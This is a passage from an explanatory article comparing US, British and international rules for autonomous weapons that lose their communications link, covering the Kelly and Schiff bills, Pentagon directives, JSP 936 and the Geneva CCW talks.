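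Some less prominent provisions of Kelly's bill might do more good. Operators would have to train without GPS and with degraded communications, and take regular tests in identifying targets manually. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon that could attack without supervision, testers would have to try jamming, spoofing and cutting its communications. The bill would also set up a central record of incidents, including near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. This would partly fill the gap left by inquiries that look only at shootdowns.

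| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | S. 4697 (Schiff) | S. 4682 (Kelly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New targets after a lost link | Barred for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No specific rule, but a planned autonomous mode usually needs senior approval | Barred for all weapons on uncrewed platforms | No specific rule |
| Weapon can't keep to its limits | Stop or seek input (time limits only) | Stop or obtain input (time, area and other limits) | Stop until an operator and commander have reviewed it | Operators can intervene, where practicable |
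| Information for operators | System status | System status | Status and quality of sensor data | Status and decision logic |
| Manual control under jamming | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Required where practicable and suited to the design |
| Standing | Replaced in 2023 | Latest public version; rewrite ordered | Referred to committee in June 2026 | Referred to committee in June 2026 |

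The annual defence bill is a more likely route into law than either bill alone. The Institute for Law & AI calls it one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy and reports that the drafts for fiscal 2027 contain provisions on autonomous weapons. The Senate committee has approved its version, with rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to a headline in Arms Control Today. The full Senate must still pass the bill, agree on a common text with the House and send it to the president, and provisions often change or disappear along the way.

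### Britain

Britain has no public rule specifically about lost links. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon live or by setting its operating limits in advance. A British weapon that loses its link could therefore continue to attack within those limits, as long as its sensors and navigation can still keep it within them.

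JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, turns the policy's ethical principles into duties for people who develop, buy and use AI. It covers all military AI, including office software. Organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI, assess the risks of each project and keep checking systems throughout their lives. Riskier projects need approval at a more senior level. The directive can be applied to very different weapons, but it has no clause like the American one of 2012 that gives a drone's designer a default for a lost communications link. What the drone does in that case depends on its risk assessment and on the officials who accept that assessment.

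Britain also has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt one, but the government declined. Without one, it is harder to say whether a drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has become a different kind of weapon and needs a new approval.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, would have been the most natural source of an international rule on lost contact. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Those limits would apply whether or not the weapon was in contact with its operators, but the group's conclusions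 aren't binding.

The treaty's review conference in November 2026 could have authorised negotiations on binding rules, but members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a mandate. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the convention's 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 instead. Her article names only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist also names the United States. If both were opposed, negotiations would remain blocked even if Russia dropped its objection.

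Supporters of a treaty could take the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution there on autonomous weapons and three voted against. A treaty negotiated that way could set a common rule for weapons that lose contact, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries with the most advanced weapons might stay out. Until then, the binding international rules for a weapon that has lost sensor coverage or contact are the general ones on verification, cancellation and doubt. Each state can also set its own limits.
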